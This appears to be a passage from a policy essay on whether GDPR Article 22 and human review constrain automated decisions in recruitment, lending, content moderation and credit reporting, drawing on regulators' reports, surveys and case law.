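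People who design a system do not count as reviewers of its decisions. Foodinho argued that its employees had set its system's parameters by hand, but the Italian authority held that the software then applied them to riders without anyone considering the individual case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* takes the same view of experts who help to configure recruitment tools, because they finish their work long before anyone applies for the job.

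Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives more detailed advice. The final version followed that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In one example from the draft, a manager receives an automated warning that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has ever explained how to correct it. The manager may have the right to overrule the system and still be unable to do so. Reviewers may also hesitate if their employer punishes them for mistakes or requires them to get through a fixed number of cases a day. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per case because the time needed depends on the decision.

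Its 2024 advice to the tax service is stricter about what officials must know. The official handling a case must know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it affects the final decision. This may be manageable for a simple rule about deductions but much harder for a model that combines hundreds of factors. For such models, the 2025 draft suggests a team in which some people know the subject and others know the algorithm.

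The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has turned similar ideas into a list of controls. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, a record of every overruled result and the power to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with serious effects, it recommends that more than one person review the case independently. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so completing it does not prove that an institution complies with the law.

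The rate at which reviewers overrule the computer is probably the most informative single figure, but it can mislead. Suppose software refuses 10,000 loan applications and reviewers reverse 30 of the refusals. The reviewers did their job perfectly if those 30 were the only mistakes, but they missed 90% of the mistakes if there were 300. The EDPS recommends slipping deliberate errors into the reviewers' work where this would harm no one. A lender that planted 100 wrong refusals and found that its staff caught ten would learn much more than it would from the overall rate.

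A very high rate would not be reassuring either. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human correction is unfit for use until its designers fix it.

### What reviewers do in practice

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* looks directly at whether reviewers make a difference in recruitment, drawing on more than 30 employers that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought they used their tools only to support decisions, since hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The evidence indicated that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

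In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The successful candidates therefore get a human decision, but the worst-scoring ones, who have the most reason to object, do not.

The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the first stage would take more than 800 hours, or over 20 working weeks. Companies buy automated screening tools to avoid that work, and properly reviewing every rejection would remove much of the saving.

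The ICO did not audit the employers or examine whether they had rejected good candidates. The thirty-odd employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. Employers confident enough to talk to their regulator might well be more careful than average, in which case the true picture is worse, but they may also use automation more.

Earlier research found similar problems in content moderation. According to the Dutch authority's draft, Ben Wagner (2019) described poorly paid workers at a large social network who usually had only a few seconds to judge each item that an algorithm had flagged. Wagner concluded that the network included them partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, said that organisations have people rubber-stamp results to evade regulation, a practice the witness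 called "quasi-automation". The witness alleged deliberate evasion, but the ICO's employers could just as easily have misjudged how much their managers were doing.

Even reviewers who have time may not correct the computer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This result is more worrying than one from students or members of the public because the participants had relevant professional experience, though no real jobs or loans were at stake.

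A score can also change what people pay attention to. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about detaining defendants before trial or granting government loans. Participants who saw a risk score for loan applicants became more cautious, and the amount of aid fell by 8.3%. Some of them may have given risk more weight even when they disagreed with individual scores, an effect that a high rate of overruling would not reveal.

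The Dutch draft cites British research which found that London police using live facial recognition trusted it about three times as often as was justified. The draft also warns that people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are. Human review can therefore make a decision worse, for instance if a reviewer overrides a fair score out of personal prejudice.

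Green extended the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and obtain public approval before introducing the algorithm.

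Some regulators now accept much of this. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that just including a human in the process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Respondents to the Dutch consultation worried that reviewers could legitimise a system while making it less accountable, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

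Green's criticism applies most strongly to reviewers who see only a score and have little time. A reviewer with extra information can catch mistakes that the software cannot. In the Dutch authority's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the worker had been at the dentist. A manager who knows this can correct the result in seconds, without understanding any statistics. This works only if the manager reviews the result, and in the ICO's case study the manager barely looked at the candidates marked red.

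### Could few cases mean that the rule worked?

A rule can change behaviour without anyone invoking it. If a bank's lawyers decide that automatic refusals are too risky and the bank drops the system, neither the regulator nor the courts will hear about it. The potential fines are large enough to make such a decision plausible.

The plans in Saxony and Bulgaria that regulators found unlawful are known only because a regulator was involved. If an organisation's own data protection officer had given the same advice, there would be no public record. The few known cases could therefore be a small part of the article's total effect.

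This argument is strongest if Article 22 is a prohibition, because a company must then comply before anyone objects. Thouvenin and colleagues explain that if the article instead gives people a right to exercise, the company can automate as it likes but must be able to decide in another way when someone asks and no exception applies.

Most scholars read the article as a prohibition. Some pointed to the drafting of the GDPR, since the European Parliament had proposed a right to "object" to profiling and the final text dropped the word. By 2022 one Austrian and two Dutch courts had also called the article a prohibition, but none had explained why. Thouvenin and colleagues argued instead that the article's purpose and its relationship to the EU's planned AI Act favoured a right that people exercise. In their view, a prohibition expresses a fundamental distrust of automated decisions. Many customers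 may be happy to get a loan in seconds, and a right would let them do so while others asked for a person to decide.

The CJEU chose the prohibition reading in OQ's case. Mike supports it because, in practice, a right to object would put most of the burden on the people least able to bear it. The right to object that critics prefer would work reasonably well for an informed applicant who has obviously been refused, but badly for a delivery rider whose score is hidden.

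European regulators had treated the article as a prohibition since 2017, but before the ruling in December 2023 some serious scholars thought companies did not have to act until a customer objected. If companies followed that advice, a lack of objections before 2024 does not suggest that they had changed their systems.

Djeffal thinks the article imposes a duty about design, which requires even more than a prohibition would. Under this duty, an organisation must assess the benefits and harms of the whole system and build people's rights and interests into it, including how staff work with it. The Dutch authority's 2024 advice comes close to this view when it describes Article 22 as a ban on arranging processes so that they violate the right. Before launching its software, a lender would then have to consider how an applicant with an unusual income could explain their circumstances and who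 would listen.

Djeffal's reading fits the text best where an organisation relies on an exception, because the article then requires suitable measures to protect people. The opening sentence mentions only a right, so a full duty of design is harder to derive from it. If Djeffal is right, however, we should judge the article's success by how organisations build their systems rather than by how many people invoke it.

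### Signs of changed behaviour

Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The figure was 10% among large businesses. The low overall figure may not reflect restraint, because small firms may have no use for such systems. The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their software as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that true automation is rare from the fact that people are still involved in many systems. That inference is doubtful, because most employers in the ICO's recruitment findings also believed that people were involved.

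In another survey, by contrast, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc, a company that sells background checks, ran this survey and asked people in only one line of work, so the figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Still, if the rule had strongly deterred employers, far fewer recruiters should have been willing to say this.

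In finance, the evidence is more consistent with real human involvement. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of financial firms used AI. Of their AI applications, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms may have kept people involved because of Article 22, because of financial regulation or because they did not trust the software. The survey cannot show whether those people behave like CaixaBank's employees or like the lenders who almost always followed SCHUFA's scores.

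Companies that use AI generally report that they supervise it. In a British government study, 84% said they checked its output, 67% said they checked it significantly and 2% reported no oversight. Most of these uses probably do not involve important decisions about individuals. The companies' answers may also be unreliable, because the employers in the recruitment findings would presumably have said that they checked the output too.

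Impact assessments should show whether organisations thought about the rules before they introduced a system. Some employers in the ICO's study had not completed one in full before they started, and many of the assessments the ICO reviewed did not meet the legal minimum. In August 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the Dutch data protection authority urgently asked the tax service for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The government had sought legal advice on the subject the year before, but that was still late for a rule meant to shape the design of such tools.

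People seldom campaign against a rule that has no effect, so attempts to remove Article 22 suggest that it burdens organisations to some extent. In 2021 a British taskforce of three Conservative MPs, set up to find regulations worth cutting, recommended removing it from UK law. Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed the idea, and ministers kept a version of the article. But the MPs may have been responding more to companies' uncertainty about the law than to any systems that companies had given up. In a survey the ICO cites, 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI, but the question was not about Article 22.

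A better test may soon be possible, because the UK has relaxed its version of the prohibition and the EU has not. If fully automated refusals became much more common in the UK than in similar EU countries, that would suggest the old rule had deterred companies from fully automating these decisions.

So far, the evidence from British recruitment points more to nominal human review than to real compliance. The evidence on credit is more mixed, and elsewhere there is too little to support a general conclusion. There is weaker evidence that organisations deliberately designed their systems around the definition. The ICO found some that intended to keep their processing outside the rules, and it saw a tension between that aim and their wish to hire efficiently. But it also thought that some employers had wrongly classified their tools. A rejected candidate is treated the same whether the employer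 added a careless reviewer to avoid the law or honestly overestimated its reviewer.

How an organisation classifies its system also affects whether anyone can invoke the right. Many of the employers in the ICO's study did not think they were making automated decisions, so their privacy notices did not properly tell candidates about them or explain the logic involved. These employers also had not set up the specific safeguards the law requires, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. A rejected candidate who used one of those procedures might have got a human review without either side connecting it with data protection law.

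## Why do people who could object not do so?

Candidates are unlikely to find out about an automated decision if the employer does not recognise it as one. Even those who find out must take several more steps before anyone can count an objection. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call these steps naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Blaming means holding someone responsible for it and believing that something could be done. Claiming means asking that person or organisation for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they refuse, stall or offer only part of the remedy.

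One of their examples is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became a recognised disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers came to see this as a problem. A jobseeker who expects most employers to turn them down may likewise take one more rejection for granted.

A refused borrower can drop out at any of these steps. They may assume they earn too little and never see the refusal as a mistake. They may suspect a mistake but blame their own paperwork. Or they may blame the lender but complain only to their family and apply somewhere else. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential disputes disappear early, and naming may be the critical step. But they were proposing a research framework, and they admitted that naming is hard to study because asking people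 whether something harmed them can change their answer.

### Knowing that a computer decided

*Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (Revealing Reality, 2025) reports on online focus groups with 33 people in the UK who had recently applied for jobs. Most thought automated decisions were already common in recruitment, but none could recall seeing any information about them while applying. Some guessed that a decision had been automated when they received a very quick rejection or identical emails from different employers.

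These clues are unreliable. A recruiter can read an application carefully and then send a standard email, while software can wait a week before sending a rejection. Even the researchers could not be certain which participants had experienced an automated decision. They had also picked one of the four groups for its negative attitudes, so we cannot estimate from the study what share of jobseekers know, but none of the 33 participants remembered a notice.

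Some people who could object may have received a privacy notice without reading it. A recruiter told researchers that few candidates read the privacy policy on careers websites. In the 2019 Eurobarometer survey, only 13% of internet users said they read privacy statements in full, and 37% did not read them at all. Length was by far the most common reason for not reading them in full.

The ICO points out that candidates can see when an employer is using an automated tool, for example because they have to play an assessment game. But employers often described the tool only in general terms or referred candidates to another company's privacy policy. A candidate could therefore know that a computer had scored the game but not that a low score meant nobody would look at their application.

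Awareness seems to be low for loans and benefits too. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. A refused borrower who has never heard of such a system is unlikely to ask whether one made the decision, although some borrowers may know about credit scores without thinking of them as AI.

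### Knowing about the right

Of the six rights in the Eurobarometer survey, the right to have a say in automated decisions was the least known, at 41%, and the least used, at 8%. By comparison, 65% of respondents knew of the right of access and 18% had used it.

Lower awareness explains only part of this difference. Assuming people used only rights they had heard of, about one in five of those who knew about the right on automated decisions had used it, compared with more than one in four for access. If awareness of the right on automated decisions rose to 65% and one in five of those aware of it still used it, use would rise from 8% to about 13%, closing roughly half the gap. The rest could come from people not knowing when a computer has made a decision about them, or from having no decision to contest.

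The 8% figure is also surprisingly high. It represents about 2,200 of the survey's 27,524 respondents, far more than the number of published Article 22 cases in all of Europe. Most of these people may have settled the matter directly with a company, in which case people use the right much more often than the published cases suggest. But the survey question described the right loosely, as having a say when, for instance, an algorithm decides on a loan, so someone who had phoned a bank to complain about a refusal could reasonably have said yes. The survey also took place only ten months after the GDPR took effect, when few people can have had time to use the new version of the right.

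Knowing about the right is of limited use to people who do not know where to complain. Only a fifth of respondents knew which public authority was responsible for protecting their data, rising to 29% among those who had stayed in education until at least the age of 20. France, which has the oldest of the laws discussed here, had the lowest awareness of the GDPR in the EU, at 44%, although some French respondents may have known the national law better than the European one.

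### What happens after someone asks

A person who gets this far can ask the company for their data and an explanation. Complaints in Ireland suggest that companies often handle these requests badly. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), people contacted the Commission most often because an organisation had not responded to an access request. Access also accounted for 42% of complaints under the GDPR. Organisations that withheld information frequently failed to explain why. We cannot estimate how common such failures are from complaints, because people who receive a full answer have no reason to complain.

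Some organisations did not answer the regulator either. In 2025 its staff made 13 visits to organisations that had ignored a request or failed to engage with a complaint, including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Some businesses had closed, and others cooperated once staff explained the law. A large lender is unlikely to ignore a regulator, but a small employer using a bought-in recruitment tool might.

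The Irish regulator found that most access complaints arose from another dispute, such as a conflict with an employer, an argument about money or poor customer service. This fits the idea that people make claims after they have blamed someone. An employee in conflict with a manager knows whom to blame and may want documents to use in the dispute. A jobseeker rejected by software after two minutes has no relationship with the employer and may not even remember the application a month later.

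*The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) examined the websites of selected data protection authorities in 11 EU countries. It was generally easy to find out how to submit a complaint, but the authorities said little about what would happen next and almost nothing about non-profit organisations that could help. They also had different requirements for evidence and for contacting the company first. Complaining in one country about a company in another was much harder.

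Cases can then take a long time. Of the 2,569 complaints the Data Protection Commission concluded in 2025, 1,691 (66%) had arrived before that year. That year, 3,385 cases entered its complaint process, so the number waiting grew by about 800. In Luxembourg, the CNPD's *Annual report 2025* (2026) lists 846 new complaints and 1,909 handled in total, which suggests that more than half came from earlier years. A simple complaint may still finish quickly, but someone who needs a car loan this month cannot rely on that.

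A complaint may also not get the person what they wanted. An employee of the Irish Prison Service complained that it had used security cameras to monitor attendance. The regulator found that the prison service had failed to justify using the footage in a disciplinary case, and issued a reprimand. This formal statement of disapproval could help other employees, but it does not award the complainant any money. Many other complaints end with advice or an amicable settlement, which may suit a customer who only wants an answer.

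People generally have to go to court to get compensation. The GDPR allows it for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress, but the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. A refused borrower has to show what harm the breach caused. If the lender would have refused the loan after a proper review, the borrower may have lost no money because of the breach.

### The organisation has done this before

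Legal disputes also favour people with practice. In his 1974 essay on United States courts, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who have many similar cases. A person injured in a car accident is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. Most people who contest an automated refusal are one-shotters, while a large lender or credit agency may deal with hundreds of similar objections.

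A lender that handles many disputes has several advantages over a single customer. It writes the contract and keeps the records, and its lawyers already know the subject. It can accept losing an individual case because it cares about its overall results over many years. If it expects a ruling that would help other customers, it can settle the case. The customer will often accept, because they want the loan and have little use for a precedent. Over time, the published rulings will tend to favour repeat players like the lender, since they settled many of the cases they would have lost.

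Galanter called his argument speculative, and the best-known cases on Article 22 fit it only partly. If the CJEU had accepted that erasing OQ's score left nothing to decide, SCHUFA would have avoided a precedent. Galanter would expect this kind of ending, whatever the company's reasons for erasing the score. But OQ and CK persisted for years and won rulings that were bad for credit agencies. A privacy organisation or trade union can also become a repeat player, as noyb has. It can learn from each case and, if the person involved agrees, turn down a settlement that would help only that person.

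Galanter noted that the most successful repeat players may be those "whose antagonists opt for resignation" and never bring a claim.

### What happens to 100,000 refusals?

To see how these steps combine, suppose that lenders' software refuses 100,000 applications. All the percentages below are invented, although the share of people who know about the right is close to the 41% in the European survey. The last column shows, for each step, how many claims there would be if everyone passed it and the other percentages stayed the same.

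| Step | Share who pass | People left | Claims if everyone passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software decided | 20% | 20,000 | 500 |
| Know they can object | 40% | 8,000 | 250 |
| Suspect a mistake | 25% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Have a decision that Article 22 covers | 50% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Make the effort | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |

Only 100 of the 100,000 people, or 0.1%, make a claim. Most drop out at the first step, where 80,000 never learn that software made the decision. That number is so high partly because everyone starts at this step. The effort of claiming stops a larger proportion, nine out of ten of the people who reach it. Making it effortless would produce 1,000 claims, compared with only 500 if everyone were told about the software.

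This ranking depends heavily on the invented numbers. If only 2% learned that software had decided, there would be 10 claims. Telling everyone would then raise the number to 500, while removing the effort would raise it only to 100. The focus groups suggest that, at least in recruitment, the share who learn this could be that low.

The steps also affect one another. Suppose every refusal came with a plain message saying that software made the decision and a button to request a review. Perhaps 90% would then learn about the software, 90% would know they could object and 30% of those with a suitable case would make the effort. With the other two percentages unchanged, there would be about 3,000 claims, 30 times as many as before. The CNIL recommends that lenders tell applicants about re-examination at the outset, which could have some of this effect, particularly if lenders repeat the information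 when they refuse someone.

Someone with good reason to object may not suspect a mistake. For example, a lender's software could confuse them with another person of the same name, and they would see only the refusal. People who do suspect a mistake may be wrong, so more claims would not necessarily mean more justice.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of the 100 claimants can get the same loan elsewhere but will pay €150 more in interest. If human reviewers reverse one refusal in five, asking for a review is worth €30 to her on average. That may justify an hour of her time, but probably not another five hours on a complaint to the regulator. Paying a lawyer €2,000 would make no financial sense even if she were certain to win, unless she could recover most of the fee or claim for more than the interest.

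The lender has much more at stake than the applicant. Suppose an unfavourable ruling would require its employees to review 10,000 refusals a year, at €15 each. Losing a dispute worth €150 to her could then cost the lender €150,000 a year, so it could rationally spend far more on lawyers than she could. Approving her loan before a judge rules would be cheaper still.

People with more to lose have a better reason to object. A driver who loses an Uber account may lose a livelihood, and a family that loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent. But they may also have less money and time for a dispute. Not everyone weighs the stakes against the effort in this way. CK fought for more than five years over a €10-a-month phone contract. Some people want an answer on principle, but if a system depends on them to object, very few of the decisions it makes will be challenged.

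### Perhaps people do not want to object

A simpler explanation is that people are content with automated decisions. Someone whose loan application is approved by software has nothing to contest, and many refused applicants may accept that they could not afford the repayments. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, people saw more benefits than concerns in using AI to assess loan repayment. The ICO concluded from the focus groups that people were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs.

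But every participant in those focus groups reacted strongly against fully automated decisions in recruitment. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey, also found that the public was averse to AI assessing the risk that someone will not repay a loan. The two findings on loans may differ because of how the questions were asked. In the government survey, people chose between two uses of AI, so lending was compared with uses such as detecting cancer. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about the benefits and concerns of each use separately.

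Neither question covers how people felt about being refused. Someone can approve of credit scoring and still be furious about a mistake in their own score. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% said procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, which suggests that people value being able to object even if they don't expect to do it often. Contentment probably explains much of the silence among people who got what they wanted, but it is a less convincing explanation for those who did not.

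Some jobseekers may also find it quicker and more worthwhile to apply elsewhere than to complain about a rejection. One focus group participant estimated a response rate of about 1% for direct applications, and some sent their CVs to as many companies as possible. Applying elsewhere helps less if several employers use the same screening tool, which could reject the same person each time.

### Perhaps they use other laws

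People may also object through other routes. A benefit recipient can use an ordinary administrative appeal, an employee may prefer discrimination law, and a borrower may use a lender's consumer complaints procedure. The Irish finding that most access complaints arise from another dispute supports this, because people may be using data protection law to get documents for that dispute.

It is hard to say how many objections this accounts for, because a complaint about a refused loan need not mention software. The explanation seems strongest for public benefits, where people have an ordinary right of appeal, and weaker for recruitment. A rejected candidate usually needs to know how a screening tool treated other people to show that it discriminates, and a rejection email does not include that information. So even when discrimination law gives candidates a stronger claim, they may not notice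 that they have it.

### Complaints written with AI

Since 2025, chatbots have made it much easier to write a complaint. New cases at Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose by 45% in 2025, from 11,091 to 16,160, and the regulator says many people used AI to make their complaints. Some pasted their prompts or the chatbot's follow-up replies into the complaint form, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). The paper reported that the total was on course to pass 20,000 in 2026.

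Other regulators also reported large increases for 2025:

- Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor rose from 555 to 2,725, which it linked to the growing use of AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.
- In the German state of Hesse they rose by 58% to 6,070. Heise's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches* names AI as one reason for the pressure on German authorities, along with cheap technology and video surveillance.
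- Spain's authority received 30,931, an increase of 64%. apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more* (2026) attributes this to the widespread use of new technologies and growing concern about privacy.
- In Luxembourg complaints rose by 40%, but the regulator's announcement does not link the increase to AI drafting.

Complaints rose less sharply in France. Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* puts the increase at 10%, and the CNIL's totals for the two years imply 13%. French complainants can use much the same chatbots as Irish ones, so chatbots alone cannot explain the surges elsewhere. Authorities also count complaints differently and ask for different evidence before accepting them. AI drafting is probably an important cause in Ireland, where the regulator has seen the submissions, but the evidence is weaker for Spain and Hesse.

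Many of the additional complaints achieve little. The Data Protection Commission warns that using AI to generate complaints can often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. The Irish total of 16,160 includes requests for advice, and the number of cases that entered the complaint process rose more slowly, by 27%. These made up 21% of new cases, down from about 24% the year before. Most complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor were inadmissible. Many concerned private companies or national authorities, which it does not supervise, so chatbots may well have been sending people to the wrong regulator.

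Valid complaints can be delayed too, because the same employees have to read everything. The Irish regulator said the volume had directly affected its response times. It concluded 9% more complaints in 2025 but still could not keep up. Chatbots that save people time writing complaints can therefore make others wait longer, unless regulators get more staff or sort complaints faster.

None of these totals counts complaints about automated decisions separately, so it is unclear whether AI has increased the use of Article 22. Refused borrowers could use a chatbot to learn about the right as well as to draft the letter. In the invented example, doubling the share who make the effort would turn 100 claims into 200. But borrowers cannot learn from a chatbot how a particular lender reached its decision unless the lender has disclosed it. Felstiner and colleagues warned in 1980 that making disputes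 easier to pursue may mainly help people who already know they have one. AI drafting could likewise bring more letters from people who already suspect the software and none from those who think they just earn too little.

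## Do similar rights constrain systems when many people use them?

If AI-written complaints or clearer notices led many more people to object to automated decisions, organisations might still keep making those decisions in the same way. We can learn little from Article 22 about whether objections change these systems, because the public record contains so few of them. We can learn more from three areas where many more people have objected: content moderation on social media in the EU, credit reporting in the United States, and Robodebt, an Australian programme that calculated welfare debts by computer.

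Suppose software makes a million decisions a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If half of the people affected appeal and win, the right has helped 5,000 people. That would be an excellent result, but the software will make another 10,000 mistakes the next year unless someone fixes the cause. Halving the error rate would spare 5,000 people every year, including some who would never have noticed the mistake.

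### 165 million appeals

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users appeal when a platform removes their content, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. A platform that restricts someone's content must give reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The right to appeal applies whether a person or software made the decision, so users don't have to show that it was fully automated, a requirement that has defeated claims under Article 22 of the GDPR. Platforms also cannot use software alone to decide appeals.

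In two years, people used this right to appeal 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

These reversals corrected a great many mistakes, but they do not show that platforms went on to make fewer. We would have to track one platform's mistakes over time to find out, but the Commission's total combines all platforms, and *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that nobody can use such a total to check an individual one. Even with figures for each platform, a falling reversal rate could mean either that moderation had improved or that reviewers had become less willing to admit mistakes.

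Appeals also tend to leave the rules unchanged. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. A user who wins an appeal against one of these decisions has usually shown that the platform misapplied its own rule, so the platform can restore the post without changing the rule or the software that misapplied it.

### When platforms can ignore the result

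Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms and charges users nothing. Its decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Platforms handle roughly 80 million internal appeals a year, so well under one in a thousand reaches a dispute body, even allowing for the bodies other than the centre. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People choose which decisions to dispute, so this is not the platforms' general error rate.

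The centre never saw the content in 72% of its decisions. If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When a user wins by default, nobody independent has examined the suspension, and Meta does not have to lift it. The centre says it hears every week from users frustrated by this.

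The effect of a decision depends heavily on the platform. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, although the Meta figures reflect poorly on it.

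There is little evidence that these disputes have changed platforms' rules or models. Eder and colleagues explain that a platform could look for patterns in the decisions it lost, then adjust the threshold at which its software removes a post or retrain its moderators. Platforms have some incentive to do this because they pay the dispute bodies' fees, but the article gives no example of a platform that has done it.

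The hate speech cases are a harder test. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that platforms had refused to remove. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 of them and disagreed with the platform in 68% of cases. For the Slovak group, digiQ, the figure was 84%, and most of its cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had not assessed. This looks like a recurring weakness that a platform could fix. Yet the centre knows of platforms carrying out its decisions in only a handful of cases. A platform that leaves those posts up has probably not retrained its filters to catch similar ones, though it could have done so without telling anyone.

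### Disputes about American credit files

One of the main obstacles to using Article 22 is that people do not know what went wrong. In American credit reporting, the law removes that obstacle. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a copy of the report and dispute any errors, both for free, and the agency must normally reinvestigate within 30 days. The right is narrower than Article 22 in one respect, because an applicant can have someone else's debt removed from their file but cannot use a dispute to challenge how a scoring formula weighs their own debts.

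In its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, described how the company, one of the three big credit agencies, handles disputes. Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, or more than nine million a year. It accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

For most disputes about debts, Equifax reduces the complaint to one or two numeric codes and sends it to the company that reported the debt. A customer who complains online has to choose from a short list of descriptions that covers less than a quarter of the codes. The company replies with a two-digit code meaning that the information is correct or that Equifax should change or delete it. In the vast majority of cases Equifax does as the company says, without reviewing the answer. Customers can attach evidence, but the CFPB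 found that staff did not look at most of the documents sent through the website.

A computer can therefore handle a person's objection to another computer's mistake. This is probably hard to avoid entirely when nine million disputes arrive each year, but Equifax also failed to learn from them. According to the CFPB, it had no process for considering whether a particular company kept supplying bad data, and no effective way to notice that a customer was disputing the same error again or that a corrected error had returned to the file. Equifax presumed that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. The CFPB concluded that some people were trapped in a cycle of repeated disputes.

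The order is a clearer example of general change than any of those disputes. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty and change its systems. The changes listed in Goodwin's *CFPB Resolves Allegations of Improper Investigations of Credit Reporting Errors* (2025), a law firm's summary, include identifying repeat disputes, preventing deleted errors from returning and auditing how Equifax handles disputes. They should help people who have never written to the CFPB.

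People can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards each complaint to the company. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, more than 37 times as many as in 2019. Fewer people than that complained, because one person can complain several times and a single submission can produce complaints about four companies. Companies closed 40% of the complaints they received by providing non-monetary relief, such as a correction to a file.

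This average combines very different results. The news organisation ProPublica found that Experian, another of the big three, had resolved nearly 20% of complaints in customers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. By October 2025 the third agency, TransUnion, was granting relief about half as often as before. Equifax showed no similar decline.

The CFPB blames much of the growth in complaints on duplicate and false submissions, which it says AI tools have made easier to produce. More bad complaints would lower the success rate. But people can send the same complaint to all three agencies, so bad complaints would probably have lowered Equifax's rate too. The consent order may explain the difference, although one company is weak evidence. In any case, the record number of complaints in 2025 did not make Experian or TransUnion more willing to correct their files.

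The long-run effect of disputes on the accuracy of credit files is less clear. In a 2012 study of reports from all three big credit agencies, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found mistakes in the files of about 20% of consumers. For 5% of consumers, the errors could have made products such as car loans more expensive. By then, Americans had been able to dispute their files for about four decades. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, still relies on this study. That suggests there is no good recent measurement to compare it with.

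### Robodebt

The Australian government began testing Robodebt in 2015 and expanded it the following year. The scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when they had correctly reported earning nothing. The government could then demand some of the benefits back unless the person proved what they had earned each fortnight, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

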